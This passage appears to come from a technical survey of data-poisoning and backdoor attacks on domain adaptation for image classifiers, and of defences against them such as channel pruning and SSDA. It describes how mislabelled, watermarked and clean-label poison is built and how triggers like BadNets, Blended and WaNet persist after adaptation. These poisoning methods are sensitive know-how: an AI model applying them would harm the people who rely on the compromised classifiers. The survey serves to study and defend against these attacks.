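The remaining quantities describe the correct labels. fS(z) is the probability that a source image with features z belongs to the first class, and fT(z) is the same probability for a target image. The average disagreement between fS and fT is eS(fS, fT) over source features and eT(fS, fT) over target features.

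The known upper bound is

eT(h) ≤ eS(h) + D1 + min{eS(fS, fT), eT(fS, fT)}.

UDA methods reduce the first two terms and usually assume that the third is small. If it is large, the bound permits a large target error but does not prove that there will be one. Mehra and colleagues therefore add a lower bound:

eT(h) ≥ max{eS(fS, fT), eT(fS, fT)} − eS(h) − D1.

The proof is short. If h rarely disagrees with either labelling rule on the target features, the two rules can rarely disagree with each other there, so

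eT(fS, fT) ≤ eT(h, fS) + eT(h),

where eT(h, fS) is how often h departs from the source rule on target features. That quantity can exceed eS(h) by at most D1, because the only change is the set of features over which one takes the average. Substituting and rearranging gives the result for target features, and the same argument works for source features.

Suppose the source error is 0.02 and D1 is 0.03. If the labelling rules agree everywhere, the target error is at most 0.05. If they disagree on 90% of both domains, the target error is between 0.85 and 0.95. The owner would see the same source error and alignment in both cases, and couldn't measure the disagreement without target labels.

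When the source error and D1 are both zero, the target error equals the disagreement between the rules. This nearly restates the problem, since a classifier that copies the source rule must fail wherever the target rule differs. The bound still covers cases that earlier theory missed. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) had proved a lower bound for methods of this kind, but Mehra and colleagues point out that it gives no information when each class is equally common in both domains. A small amount of poison hardly changes how common the classes are.

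### Perfect alignment with every label swapped

Suppose each image has two features, written as coordinates. Photographed kettles are at (−1, 1) and photographed teapots at (−1, −1). Half of the unlabelled drawings are at (1, 1) and half at (1, −1).

The first coordinate only separates photographs from drawings, so an alignment method discards it. The second coordinate is 1 for half of each domain and −1 for the other half, so the domains align perfectly on it. The rule "kettle if the coordinate is positive" classifies every photograph correctly.

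The rule is also right for every drawing if the drawings at (1, 1) are kettles, but wrong for every drawing if they are teapots. In the teapot case, eS(h) and D1 are both 0, the disagreement between the labelling rules is 1, and both bounds give a target error of exactly 1. The method cannot distinguish the two cases because it receives the same data in both.

Mehra and colleagues ran a version of this example with clouds of points and got a target error above 0.99 when the labels were swapped. In another arrangement, the source classes lay above and below the centre and the target classes to its left and right. Two diagonal directions aligned the domains equally well, and the method chose each about half the time. One gave a target error below 0.001 and the other about 0.33. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) had described a similar ambiguity. An attacker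 can exploit this ambiguity, because a little false information about the target labels may make the method choose the wrong solution.

### Three kinds of poison

In each attack, the attacker adds examples to the source data without changing the existing ones and takes no part in training.

| Poison | What the attacker adds | Labels | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled target images | Unaltered images from the target domain | Wrong | Target images and their true classes |
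| Watermarked images | Source images with a faint target image mixed in | Wrong | Images from both domains and their true classes |
| Clean-label images | Slightly altered images that resemble one chosen test image in their features | Correct | The test image, its true class, images of another class, and the means to run the adaptation method |

All three attacks need target images, which the owner of the source data does not normally have. The attacker could be a supplier who knows where the customer will use the model, or someone who can collect similar images from a public source.

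For digits, Mehra and colleagues labeled each poisoned image as the next digit, so a 1 was labeled 2. For office objects, they chose the wrong class whose features were closest, and finding that class requires a model trained on the clean source data.

A watermarked image is the weighted average

p = αt + (1 − α)s,

where t is a target image, s is the most similar source image of the same class, and α sets how visible the target image is. With an α of 0.1, each pixel is 10% target and 90% source. The result looks like it belongs in the source data, but its label is still visibly wrong. A reviewer would see an ordinary 3 labelled "4".

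The clean-label attack avoids that problem but aims only to make the model misclassify one target image. For example, to make the model classify a certain 3 as an 8, the attacker takes correctly labelled 8s and alters them slightly so that their features are close to the 3's. The adapted model then tends to group the 3 with the 8s. Because the victim's training will change the features again, the attacker alternates between adjusting the images and retraining the model.

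### Results on digits and office objects

The digit tests used four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), the same digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M), digits from US mail (USPS) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). Besides DANN, CDAN and MCD, Mehra and colleagues tested SSL, which aligns the domains by also training the network to recognise how far an image is rotated. The table gives the range of target accuracy over four pairs of datasets.

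| Method | No poison | Mislabelled source images | Mislabelled target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 76–93% | 70–93% | 0.5–5.8% |
| CDAN | 74–96% | 73–93% | 0.6–12.3% |
| MCD | 88–96% | 83–93% | 0.4–2.1% |
| SSL | 67–93% | 62–91% | 0.3–9.9% |

Random guessing would get about 10% of digits right, so an accuracy near zero means the models could still tell the digits apart but systematically mislabelled them. Plots of DANN's features support this, showing USPS 1s grouped with MNIST 2s. Mislabelled source images did little damage because their labels conflicted with those of thousands of correctly labelled source images.

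In these tests, the attacker added poisoned images to the source data, in a number equal to 10% of the target dataset's size. From MNIST to USPS, with 2,000 source and 1,800 target images, that is 180 poisoned images, or about 8% of the enlarged source set. Even with poison equal to 2% of the target set, or about 36 images, MCD's accuracy on the same task fell from 90% to 23% and DANN's from 92% to 64%, while CDAN's fell only from 94% to 91%. CDAN was more resistant because its pseudo-labels were still mostly correct and helped it match the right classes. At 6%, its accuracy fell to 43% because enough of the pseudo-labels were now the ones the attacker wanted.

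The office tests used Office-31, which has 4,110 images of 31 kinds of object from Amazon product pages, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Mehra and colleagues tested DANN, CDAN and a variant of each that corrects for differences in how common the classes are. Mislabelled target images lowered DANN's accuracy from 84% to 60% when it adapted from Amazon to SLR images, and from 65% to 18% in the other direction. CDAN's accuracy fell from 90% to 72% and from 71% to 11%, respectively.

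The larger losses are partly due to a larger share of poisoned images. The Amazon set is roughly five times the size of the SLR set, so poison equal to 10% of the Amazon images makes up about a third of the enlarged SLR set. In that setting, even mislabelled source images lowered DANN's accuracy to 44%. Between SLR and webcam images, which already look similar, mislabelled target images lowered accuracy by only 11 to 20 percentage points. The office models also started with features learned from the large ImageNet collection, which Mehra and colleagues believe weakened the attack.

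Watermarked images worked unevenly. These are the target accuracies from MNIST to MNIST-M for different values of α:

| Method | No poison | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 76.2% | 27.4% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| CDAN | 73.9% | 55.5% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| MCD | 94.0% | 92.2% | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| SSL | 92.8% | 53.3% | 26.6% | 12.1% |

In adaptation from MNIST to USPS, an α of 0.10 cut MCD's accuracy to 7% and left DANN's at 92%, even though MCD looks robust here. A method's resistance on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance on another.

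Mehra and colleagues tested the clean-label attack on a smaller problem, telling 3s from 8s, with only 1% poison. They attacked 20 randomly chosen test images and trained each method five times. Poison made from target images succeeded much more often than poison made from source images, which need larger changes to resemble the test image.

### Is alignment to blame?

Poison of this size usually does little harm when training and test images come from the same domain. In *On the Effectiveness of Poisoning against Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a workshop paper from the same year, Mehra and colleagues added 10% mislabelled images to a labelled training set from the target domain, and accuracy on digits fell by only about 3%. They also proved that if the added poison is a fraction ρ of the clean data, a model's error on clean data can exceed its error on the poisoned mixture by at most ρ.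 With 10% poison, a network that fits the mixture well must therefore still do well on clean data from that domain, but the theorem does not guarantee this for a different target domain.

The contrast does not establish that alignment causes the failure. In the MNIST-M test, the labelled data contained 6,000 target images with false labels and none with correct labels. A network trained on these data without adaptation might also learn the false labels. The digit and office results include an unadapted network trained on clean data but none trained on poisoned data.

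A small experiment in the appendix of the main paper includes that comparison. Mehra and colleagues used two crescent-shaped groups of points as the classes and shifted them sideways to make the target domain. With the smallest shift and 10% poison, the unadapted network's target accuracy fell from 99.6% to 53.2%, while DANN still reached 85.5%, CDAN 87.1% and MCD 65.8%. With the largest shift, all four networks scored between 41% and 46%. Adaptation therefore reduced the damage when the domains were close but made little difference when they were far apart.

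The paper's explanation of MCD's failure also suggests that alignment is not always the cause. Both label predictors learn the attacker's labels for the poisoned target images, so they come to agree on target images in general. This leaves MCD no disagreement to reduce, so it never aligns the domains, and plots of its features show 20 separate groups instead of ten. The plots for DANN do show the wrong classes brought together. Both methods are vulnerable because no correct target labels are available to contradict the false ones.

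### Attacking without the true target labels

An attacker who wants to mislabel target images in a consistent way must know their true classes. Identifying these is easy for digits but takes a specialist for medical scans. *Label-Free Poisoning Attack Against Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses pseudo-labels instead, so the attacker doesn't need true labels for the target images.

The attack starts from training examples that strongly influence the model. It then adjusts them to increase the adapted model's error on the target data, using the pseudo-labels in place of the true classes. Because the effect of the poison fades as the victim retrains the model, the attack adds a term that reduces the conflict between the attacker's goal and the victim's training. The paper reports that the attack works against several leading UDA methods.

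This should work better when the pseudo-labels are more accurate. In the digit tests by Mehra and colleagues, a network trained on MNIST without adaptation correctly classified 87% of USPS digits but only 39% of MNIST-M digits. Clean adaptation with MCD raised accuracy on MNIST-M to 94%. An attacker with both datasets could therefore run the adaptation first and use the resulting model to label the target images, so keeping target labels secret offers little protection.

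### Poisoning without a trigger

These attacks show that false information in the source data can cause errors in the target domain, but not that a backdoor can transfer from source to target. The mislabelled and watermarked images make the model fail on ordinary target images, so the attacks lower clean accuracy and there is no ASR to measure.

Anyone with a few target labels could therefore discover the attack easily. On 50 labelled USPS digits, the clean DANN model would get about 46 right, and the poisoned one would probably get none or one. But UDA is meant for use when target labels are missing. An owner who tests the model only on clean source images might notice nothing, because training still keeps the source error low.

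The clean-label attack is closer to a backdoor because it barely changes the model's behaviour on most target images. But it targets a single image, which the attacker must choose before training. The attacker cannot cause the same error on another image by adding a pattern to it.

A backdoor crosses domains only if the adapted model classifies ordinary target images correctly and still responds to the trigger, even though adaptation has changed its features. In 2023, researchers demonstrated source models that stay backdoored after adaptation. Later work such as *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024) examined triggers planted in the unlabelled target images.

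## 2023: source models that stay backdoored after adaptation

The 2021 poisoning attacks caused errors on ordinary target images. In 2023, two groups tested a stealthier attack, in which the adapted model works normally until a trigger appears. Sheng, Liang and colleagues, in *AdaptGuard*, and Ahmed, Al Arafat and colleagues, in *SSDA*, planted backdoors in source models, adapted the models to new domains with clean data, and found that the triggers often still worked. Both papers, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV, also proposed defences. A follow-up by members of Sheng's group, *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, describes them as the only two works that had revealed the weakness.

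### A malicious source and an honest adaptation

The setting is source-free domain adaptation (SFDA), so the victim receives only a trained source model and adapts it with clean target images. The attacker controls the source images, their labels and the model's training, but takes no part in the adaptation. Neither side has labels for the target images.

This attacker needs no target images, unlike all the attackers of 2021, because the trigger is the same for every image and the attacker can choose it before the victim picks a target domain. The attacker can also poison as much of the source data as they like, since nobody else will check it. Sheng and colleagues altered 10% of the source images. According to the supplement to *SSDA*, Ahmed and colleagues altered 20% for two datasets and 40% for a third. An outside annotator would have trouble hiding that many changes.

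Ahmed and colleagues state the attacker's aim formally. Let B(x) be the image x with the trigger added, and let k be the attacker's chosen class. Training on the poisoned data produces a source model Fs for which

Fs(B(xs)) = k

on source images xs. The attack succeeds if the adapted model Ft does the same on target images xt:

Ft(B(xt)) = k.

The trigger and the class are the same in both lines. Only the model and the kind of image have changed.

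Without the trigger, Ft should classify target images about as well as a clean model would. Ahmed and colleagues checked this on two pairs of domains. Accuracy after adaptation was 56.7% and 68.0% with a clean source model, and 55.6% and 67.4% with a backdoored one. A victim without target labels could not measure these accuracies, so they would not notice a drop of about one percentage point.

### How SHOT adapts a model

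Both groups ran most of their tests with SHOT, a widely used SFDA method that Liang, Hu and Feng introduced in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020). SHOT divides a model into a feature extractor, like the one in DANN, and a classifier that turns the features into a probability for each class.

The victim has no source images to compare with the target images, but the source classifier's weights still contain information about the features of each source class. SHOT therefore freezes the classifier and retrains only the source model's feature extractor, until it turns target images into features that the classifier can classify.

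With no labels to train on, SHOT relies on what good predictions should look like. Each prediction should be confident, so SHOT minimises the average entropy over the target images,

Lent = −average of Σ pk log pk,

where pk is the probability that the model gives to class k. With two classes, an undecided prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, and a prediction of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06.

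A model could satisfy this requirement by confidently calling every drawing a kettle. SHOT therefore also wants the predictions to vary across the dataset, and minimises

Ldiv = Σ p̄k log p̄k,

where p̄k is the average probability of class k over all target images. With two classes, this term is 0 if every image goes to one class and −0.69 if the images divide equally. The second term matters a great deal. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of 65 everyday objects in four styles, the unadapted model had an accuracy of 60.2%. Training for confidence alone lowered this to 55.5%, and training for confidence and variety raised it to 70.5%.

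Confidence can still reinforce mistakes. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image that belongs to the second of five classes but has predicted probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Making this prediction more confident would push the image into the first class. SHOT therefore adds pseudo-labels that depend on the target images as a group:

1. For each class, average the features of all target images, giving more weight to images that the model considers likely to belong to the class.
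2. Give each image the label of the class whose average is closest to its features.
3. Recalculate the averages from these labels and label the images once more.

The feature extractor then trains on the pseudo-labels as if they were real ones, while still minimising the other two terms. The full objective is

L = Lent + Ldiv + β·Lpseudo,

where Lpseudo is the usual classification error measured against the pseudo-labels and β is 0.3 in most of the experiments. SHOT updates the pseudo-labels after each pass through the target data, for up to 15 passes. With all three terms, accuracy on Office-Home reached 71.8%.

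### Why the backdoor can survive

Suppose the source data are photographs, the trigger is a small square, and the attacker's class is "alarm clock". After source training, a square in the image produces features that the classifier labels "alarm clock". SHOT then retrains the feature extractor on drawings, none of which contains the square, so nothing in the target data directly contradicts the backdoor. A drawing of a kettle with a square on it and the correct label "kettle" would contradict it, because the large error would train the network to ignore the square. But even if a target drawing contained the square, it would have no label, and the model would probably give it the pseudo-label "alarm clock" and train on that.

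Freezing the classifier may also help the attacker. The frozen classifier labels the same features "alarm clock" before and after adaptation, so the backdoor survives if the feature extractor still produces those features in response to the square.

This explanation is an inference. The experiments show that adapted models often give triggered target images the attacker's label, but not why. Finding the reason would take further tests, such as adding a few correctly labelled images with the trigger or comparing a frozen classifier with a retrained one.

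Research on ordinary retraining gives the explanation some support. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network for US traffic signs on Swedish signs and found that it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed a mechanism in *Fine-Pruning*. In the backdoored networks they examined, some neurons responded to the trigger but were inactive on clean images. They argued that training on clean images does not push the weights of these neurons to change, because the neurons do not affect the error.

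Their own tests show that this mechanism does not always protect a backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean images lowered the ASR only from 99% to 92% for a traffic-sign detector, but from 77% to 44% for a speech recogniser and from 100% to 0% for a face recogniser. Fine-tuning also weakened backdoors that they built to use the same neurons as clean images. All these tests used correctly labelled data from the original domain, so they are only indirect evidence about SFDA.

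Adaptation can also weaken a backdoor. When Sheng and colleagues adapted a model from artistic images to product images, the attack success rate fell rapidly at the start. Training on clean target images may have changed some of the weights that the backdoor used. Alternatively, the backdoor's features may have stayed the same while the features of real kettles and clocks grew strong enough to outweigh them.

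### Four triggers

The two groups used existing triggers, none of them designed to survive adaptation. BadNets pastes a small patch onto the image. Blended, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), faintly mixes a fixed picture, such as Hello Kitty, into the whole image. SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), adds faint vertical stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly without adding anything to it.

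Blended uses the same weighted average as the watermarked images of 2021, and Ahmed and colleagues gave the fixed picture a weight of 0.3. Their BadNets patch measured eight by eight pixels. SIG changes an image x to

x + Δ·sin(2πjf/m),

where Δ is the strength of the stripes, j the pixel's column, m the width of the image and f the number of waves across it.

Two of the triggers differ from their original versions. Barni and colleagues designed SIG as a clean-label attack that alters only images of the target class. Sheng and colleagues put SIG's stripes on images of every class and changed the labels, because the adaptation datasets are small. These changes make the backdoor easier to learn.

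The change to WaNet could matter more. WaNet assigns random shifts to the points of a k-by-k grid and interpolates smoothly between them, with s setting the strength. Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5, and describe the effect as almost invisible when k is below 6 and s is below 0.75. Ahmed and colleagues used k = 224 and s = 1. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the usual size for these networks, that gives every pixel its own random shift. The result is probably closer to fine noise than to a smooth bend, and may be easier for a network to detect.

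### Attack success rates after SHOT

Ahmed and colleagues tested BadNets, Blended and WaNet on three datasets. Office-Home has four domains (art, clip art, product images and real photographs), which make 12 source-target pairs. Office, which Mehra and colleagues used in 2021, has three domains (Amazon, SLR and webcam images), which make six pairs. VisDA-C has 12 classes and a single pair, with about 150,000 computer-generated images as the source and about 55,000 real ones as the target.

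In a model trained on the real photographs of Office-Home, all three attacks had an ASR of 100% on triggered source images. Adaptation to art barely weakened the backdoors, and the ASR on triggered art images was still 99.6% for BadNets, 98.1% for Blended and 99.9% for WaNet.

Other pairs gave very different results. The table shows the lowest and highest ASR after SHOT, with the pairs grouped by target domain.

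| Dataset | Target domain | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | Art, clip art or product images (9 pairs) | 74.2–99.6% | 77.5–99.0% | 90.7–100% |
| Office-Home | Real photographs (3 pairs) | 70.4–92.7% | 27.0–47.4% | 82.9–88.3% |
| Office | SLR or webcam images (4 pairs) | 96.6–100% | 79.9–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Office | Amazon images (2 pairs) | 38.6–68.5% | 38.1–80.5% | 42.6–78.2% |
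| VisDA-C | Real images (1 pair) | 95.8% | Not reported | 31.8% |

BadNets had an ASR of 74% from art to clip art and only 39% from webcam to Amazon images. These figures may include images that already belong to the attacker's class, since Ahmed and colleagues do not mention excluding them. Including them would raise the ASR by at most about 1.5 percentage points on Office-Home and three on Office, too little to affect the pattern.

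Within Office, each trigger had its lowest ASR when Amazon images were the target. The Amazon set has 2,817 images, the webcam set 795 and the SLR set 498. If the number of passes through the data is the same, adapting to Amazon images updates the model several times as often, which gives the backdoor more chances to fade. The source model may also have had a weaker backdoor, since a poisoning rate of 20% means about 160 poisoned webcam images or 100 poisoned SLR images, compared with about 560 for Amazon. The Office results cannot separate these explanations, because a large target set always comes with a small source set.

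Neither explanation fully accounts for the results on VisDA-C. Its source and target sets are both far larger than any in Office, and the BadNets patch survived almost intact while WaNet mostly failed. WaNet had the highest average ASR of the three triggers on the other two datasets, so a trigger's success on one dataset is a poor predictor of its success on another.

It is also unclear why Blended was weak on the real photographs of Office-Home. Blended had an ASR of 88% to 96% on product images, where clean accuracy was about as high, so the weakness does not seem to come from easily classified images having strong features that outweigh a faint overlay.

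### Other adaptation methods and networks

SHOT is not unusually vulnerable. Ahmed and colleagues also planted BadNets backdoors in models that they adapted with three other SFDA methods and measured the ASR on two pairs.

| Method | Art to clip art | Clip art to art |
|---|---|---|
| SHOT | 74.2% | 96.3% |
| G-SFDA | 97.2% | 99.6% |
| NRC | 60.7% | 83.9% |
| AaD | 79.0% | 67.7% |

NRC, which encourages target images with similar features to have the same label, was the hardest to attack on one pair, and AaD on the other. Even in the hardest case, the attacker controlled the model's predictions for most triggered images.

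The 74.2% for SHOT is low partly because of the network. Ahmed and colleagues used ResNet-50 for the main tests on Office-Home. With four other networks, the ASR for BadNets from art to clip art was between 95% and 99.8%. They also tried two other attacks with ResNet-50. ISSBA, which generates a different trigger for each image, had an ASR of 93% and 97% on the two pairs in the table. BppAttack had 44% on the first pair and 99.9% on the second, which swaps the source and target.

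### Accuracy under attack

Sheng and colleagues mainly report the share of triggered target images that the model still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a more effective attack. They tested Blended and SIG with SHOT and NRC on Office, Office-Home and DomainNet126, a larger set with 126 classes. Each figure in the table is an average over the domain pairs they tested.

| Dataset and trigger | Clean accuracy after SHOT | Under attack, before adaptation | Under attack, after SHOT | Under attack, after NRC |
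|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, Blended | 88.4% | 0.7% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| Office, SIG | 88.7% | 6.2% | 36.4% | 23.8% |
| Office-Home, Blended | 71.1% | 1.4% | 30.6% | 25.0% |
| Office-Home, SIG | 71.2% | 3.1% | 32.3% | 24.2% |
| DomainNet126, Blended | 66.3% | 0.4% | 38.7% | 40.9% |
| DomainNet126, SIG | 66.2% | 0.6% | 55.1% | 45.8% |

Adaptation weakens the backdoor, but the change of domain alone hardly affects the trigger. On Office, before adaptation, the model with the Blended backdoor correctly classified 77.9% of clean target images but only 0.7% of triggered ones. This makes sense because a kettle looks different in a drawing and a photograph, while a digitally added Hello Kitty looks much the same in both.

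The amount by which SHOT raises accuracy under attack varies widely. On Office with the Blended attack, it raised accuracy from 0.7% to 16.8%, far below the clean accuracy of 88.4%. On DomainNet126 with the SIG attack, it raised accuracy from 0.6% to 55.1%, only 11 points below the clean accuracy, so the trigger had lost most of its effect.

Results for individual pairs follow the same pattern as those of Ahmed and colleagues. With Blended on Office, accuracy under attack after SHOT was 36% to 39% when the target was the Amazon set, and 2% to 17% otherwise. On Office-Home, the three highest accuracies under the Blended attack were all on real photographs. Two groups using different poisoning rates found that backdoors survive less well in the same target domains, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

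#### Why the two measures do not match

A model can assign a triggered image the correct class, the attacker's class or some other wrong class. Accuracy under attack counts only the first outcome, and the ASR counts only the second. An accuracy of 16.8% therefore doesn't imply an ASR of 83.2%, since it is compatible with nearly any ASR from 0% to about 83%.

Sheng and colleagues report both accuracy under attack and ASR in one small test, with SHOT on Office-Home. With BadNets, accuracy was 15.5% and the ASR was 80.2%, so about 4% of the triggered images went to other wrong classes. With WaNet, accuracy was 35.0% and the ASR was 48.3%, so about 17% did. They warn that a falling ASR can therefore look like recovery when many images have moved from the attacker's class to another wrong one.

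Accuracy under attack has the opposite weakness, because it includes errors unrelated to the backdoor. The adapted WaNet model misclassified 29% of clean images. A visible overlay may also make an image harder for any model to recognise, and measuring that effect would require testing a clean model on the same altered images.

The difference between the measures may explain why the two papers seem to disagree about NRC. Sheng and colleagues found that SHOT usually defends better than NRC, which they attribute to SHOT's training on pseudo-labels. In the BadNets tests of Ahmed and colleagues, NRC had a lower ASR than SHOT on both pairs. These findings could both be right if NRC moves more triggered images into wrong classes other than the attacker's target, which would lower the ASR without raising accuracy. This explanation is a guess, because the triggers also differed.

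The small test allows one direct comparison of ASRs, since both groups used SHOT and ResNet-50 on Office-Home. For BadNets, Ahmed and colleagues' results average 89.5% over the 12 pairs, fairly close to the 80.2% that Sheng and colleagues found. For WaNet, they average 94.1%, almost twice Sheng and colleagues' 48.3%. The higher poisoning rate may explain some of this gap, and the unusual warping settings may explain more of it.

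### Is a backdoored source model enough?

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a backdoor attack in the source domain is "sufficient to attack the target domain". This conclusion comes directly after their results for real photographs and art, where all three triggers had an ASR of at least 98%. Sheng and colleagues are more cautious and write that a surviving backdoor can "result in a successful attack sometimes".

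The full results support a position between the two. Ahmed and colleagues' main tests of BadNets, Blended and WaNet with SHOT cover 56 combinations of trigger and domain pair. The ASR was at least 90% in 35 of them and below 50% in seven. "Sufficient" is accurate if it means an attacker can succeed without touching the target data or the adaptation, but too strong if it means the attack will work on whatever target the victim chooses. An attacker who doesn't know the target domain can't tell in advance whether a Blended trigger will work on 27% of images or 99%.

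A low ASR may still be enough for an attacker who can submit many pictures to a website and needs only one to get through, but fooling a camera at a particular moment requires a high ASR. The results are also less informative about cameras, because both groups added their triggers digitally.

A malicious provider may not need a backdoor to cause errors. Sheng and colleagues also calculated, for honestly trained source models, a single faint pattern that makes a model misclassify most images while changing each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. On Office-Home, two versions of this pattern still lowered the adapted model's accuracy from 71.9% to 44.9% and 40.5%. The Blended and SIG backdoors did more damage, lowering accuracy to 30.6% and 32.3%. A backdoor also lets the attacker choose the wrong answer in advance, which these patterns were not designed to do.

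Neither group tested the strongest attacker that their threat model allows. The source provider controls all of training, so it could try out the adaptation on public images and keep the trigger that survives best. Both groups instead planted standard triggers by poisoning the data and did nothing to make them last. The low attack success rates therefore show only that ordinary backdoors sometimes fade during adaptation, and one built to survive it might not.

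## 2023 to 2025: defending adaptation without source data

The victim in source-free domain adaptation (SFDA) has only a suspect source model and some unlabelled target images, and most backdoor defences need more than that. SPECTRE needs the training data, which stay with the attacker. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, and NAD retrains the model guided by a fine-tuned copy. Ahmed and colleagues list both as inapplicable because both defences need target labels. A victim could try pseudo-labels instead, but they did not test this. The only existing defence they could run was channel pruning, which needs no data.

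### Channel pruning

Each layer of a convolutional network contains many channels, and each channel applies its own filter across the whole image. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that a channel involved in a backdoor must be unusually sensitive, because a small trigger has to change the output a great deal. They estimate sensitivity from the spectral norm of the channel's weights,

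σ(A) = max ‖Ax‖ / ‖x‖,

which is the largest factor by which the matrix A can lengthen any vector x. A matrix that doubles vectors in one direction and halves them in another has a spectral norm of 2. The defence removes every channel k for which

σ(Wk) > μ + u·s,

where Wk contains the channel's weights, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer, and u sets how unusual a channel must be. In a network with a BadNets backdoor, the channels that reacted most to the trigger usually had high norms.

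Ahmed and colleagues pruned a model that SHOT had adapted from real photographs to art. The ASR for BadNets fell from 99.6% to 15.0%, but accuracy fell from 74.2% to 56.5%. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the timing, because pruning after adaptation doesn't use the target images. But they report only one result on one pair of domains, and the loss depends on u. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* tested pruning with SHOT on Office against a different attack. Accuracy fell by less than one point, but more of the backdoor survived.

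The link between high norms and backdoors also depends on how the attacker trained the model. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried values of u from 0 to 10 on classifiers built from pretrained feature extractors, and none gave both a low ASR and high accuracy. They found the link in a network trained from start to finish on poisoned images, but not in a feature extractor backdoored by a more specialised method. The source models of 2023 resemble the first network, but a malicious provider could train a model differently.

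### SSDA: compress, relabel and penalise

The defence that Ahmed and colleagues propose, SSDA, starts with a similar kind of pruning but does it before adaptation:

1. Set the weights of every channel in the source model's feature extractor to zero if its spectral norm is more than one standard deviation above the layer's mean.
2. Adapt an uncompressed copy of the source model with SHOT, and save its pseudo-labels after each pass through the target images.
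3. Train the compressed model on those pseudo-labels, with a penalty on large spectral norms.

If the norms in a layer followed a bell curve, step 1 would disable about 16% of its channels. The uncompressed copy compensates for this damage by supplying more accurate pseudo-labels than the compressed model could. The copy still has the backdoor, but it labels only clean target images, so the trigger cannot affect the labels.

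The compressed model minimises

L = Lpseudo + λ·Lnorm,

where Lpseudo is the classification error measured against the pseudo-labels. Ahmed and colleagues first define the penalty as

Lnorm = (1/N) Σ σ(Wk),

summed over the channels of all N convolutional layers. Calculating every spectral norm at every training step would be slow, so they replace σ(Wk) with trace(WkᵀWk), which they present as an upper bound. They set λ to 100.

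To measure what each part contributes, they added the parts one at a time.

| Training | Accuracy, art to clip art | ASR | Accuracy, clip art to art | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT alone | 55.6% | 74.2% | 67.4% | 96.3% |
| With compression | 10.8% | 42.1% | 16.7% | 66.1% |
| With compression and the copy's pseudo-labels | 56.5% | 34.8% | 67.7% | 47.6% |
| With compression, pseudo-labels and penalty | 56.8% | 4.3% | 68.0% | 14.3% |

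Compression alone ruins the model's accuracy, the pseudo-labels restore it, and the penalty removes most of the remaining backdoor. But the table seems to mix two attacks. Its first row matches the BadNets results in the main experiments, and its last row matches the WaNet results. WaNet's ASRs without a defence were 93.1% and 98.9%, so the full defence reduces ASR by more than the table shows.

The results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. Ahmed and colleagues report in their supplement that halving λ to 50 left ASRs of 26% and 40%, while doubling it to 200 cut accuracy to 21% and 8%. A victim without target labels could not measure either effect. The same λ worked reasonably well on three datasets, but it may not suit a new one.

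### The lemma behind the penalty

Ahmed and colleagues justify the penalty with a lemma that for any matrix A,

σ(A) ≤ trace(AᵀA).

This is false. If A is the single number 0.5, its spectral norm is 0.5 and the trace is 0.25, so the lemma would require 0.5 ≤ 0.25. The trace is the sum of the squares of A's singular values, and σ(A) is the largest singular value. The proof treats that value as if it could never exceed the sum of squares, but squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. The correct statement is

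σ(A)² ≤ trace(AᵀA).

The original lemma holds whenever σ(A) is at least 1, but that may be rare in these networks. In 36 of the 53 convolutional layers of a standard ResNet-50, the filters cover a single pixel. Each channel's weights in those layers form a single column, so σ(A)² equals the trace and the lemma fails for every nonzero σ(A) below 1. Ahmed and colleagues plot total penalties of about 50 to 80. A ResNet-50 has about 500 channels per layer on average, so if the plot describes that network, the average penalty per channel is only 0.10 to 0.16.

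The mistake weakens the explanation for the measured results but does not invalidate the results themselves, since the experiments used the trace whether or not it was an upper bound. The trace is the sum of the squares of all the entries in A, known as the squared Frobenius norm. The penalty therefore has the same form as weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight in a network towards zero in proportion to its size, so it shrinks sensitive and ordinary channels by the same percentage.

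Ahmed and colleagues credit the penalty with suppressing the channels that respond to the trigger. A simpler possible explanation is that strong weight decay erases whatever the target images do not reinforce. The penalty also shrinks weights that help recognise kettles, but training on the pseudo-labels keeps restoring them. It does not restore weights that serve only the trigger, because the trigger never appears in the target images. The penalty is much stronger than ordinary weight decay. With λ at 100 and 53 layers, it multiplies the sum of squared weights by about 1.9, whereas ordinary weight decay typically uses a factor below 0.001.

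Adapting an uncompressed model with equally strong weight decay would help separate the two explanations, but the paper includes no such test.

The norms may also misidentify channels because networks such as ResNet-50 follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales every channel's output. Doubling a channel's weights doubles its spectral norm but barely changes the rescaled output. Zheng and colleagues therefore combine the convolution and batch normalisation before measuring the norm, a step that Ahmed and colleagues do not describe.

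### Where SSDA works and where it fails

In the main tests of BadNets, Blended and WaNet, SSDA reduced the ASR to below 5% for 43 of the 56 combinations of trigger and domain pair. In some of these tests, SSDA probably removed the backdoor completely. For example, three tests on webcam images ended with the same ASR of 3.65%, or 29 of 795 images, and those 29 may be the images that really belong to the attacker's class.

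The ASR stayed above 10% in eight combinations, seven of them with WaNet.

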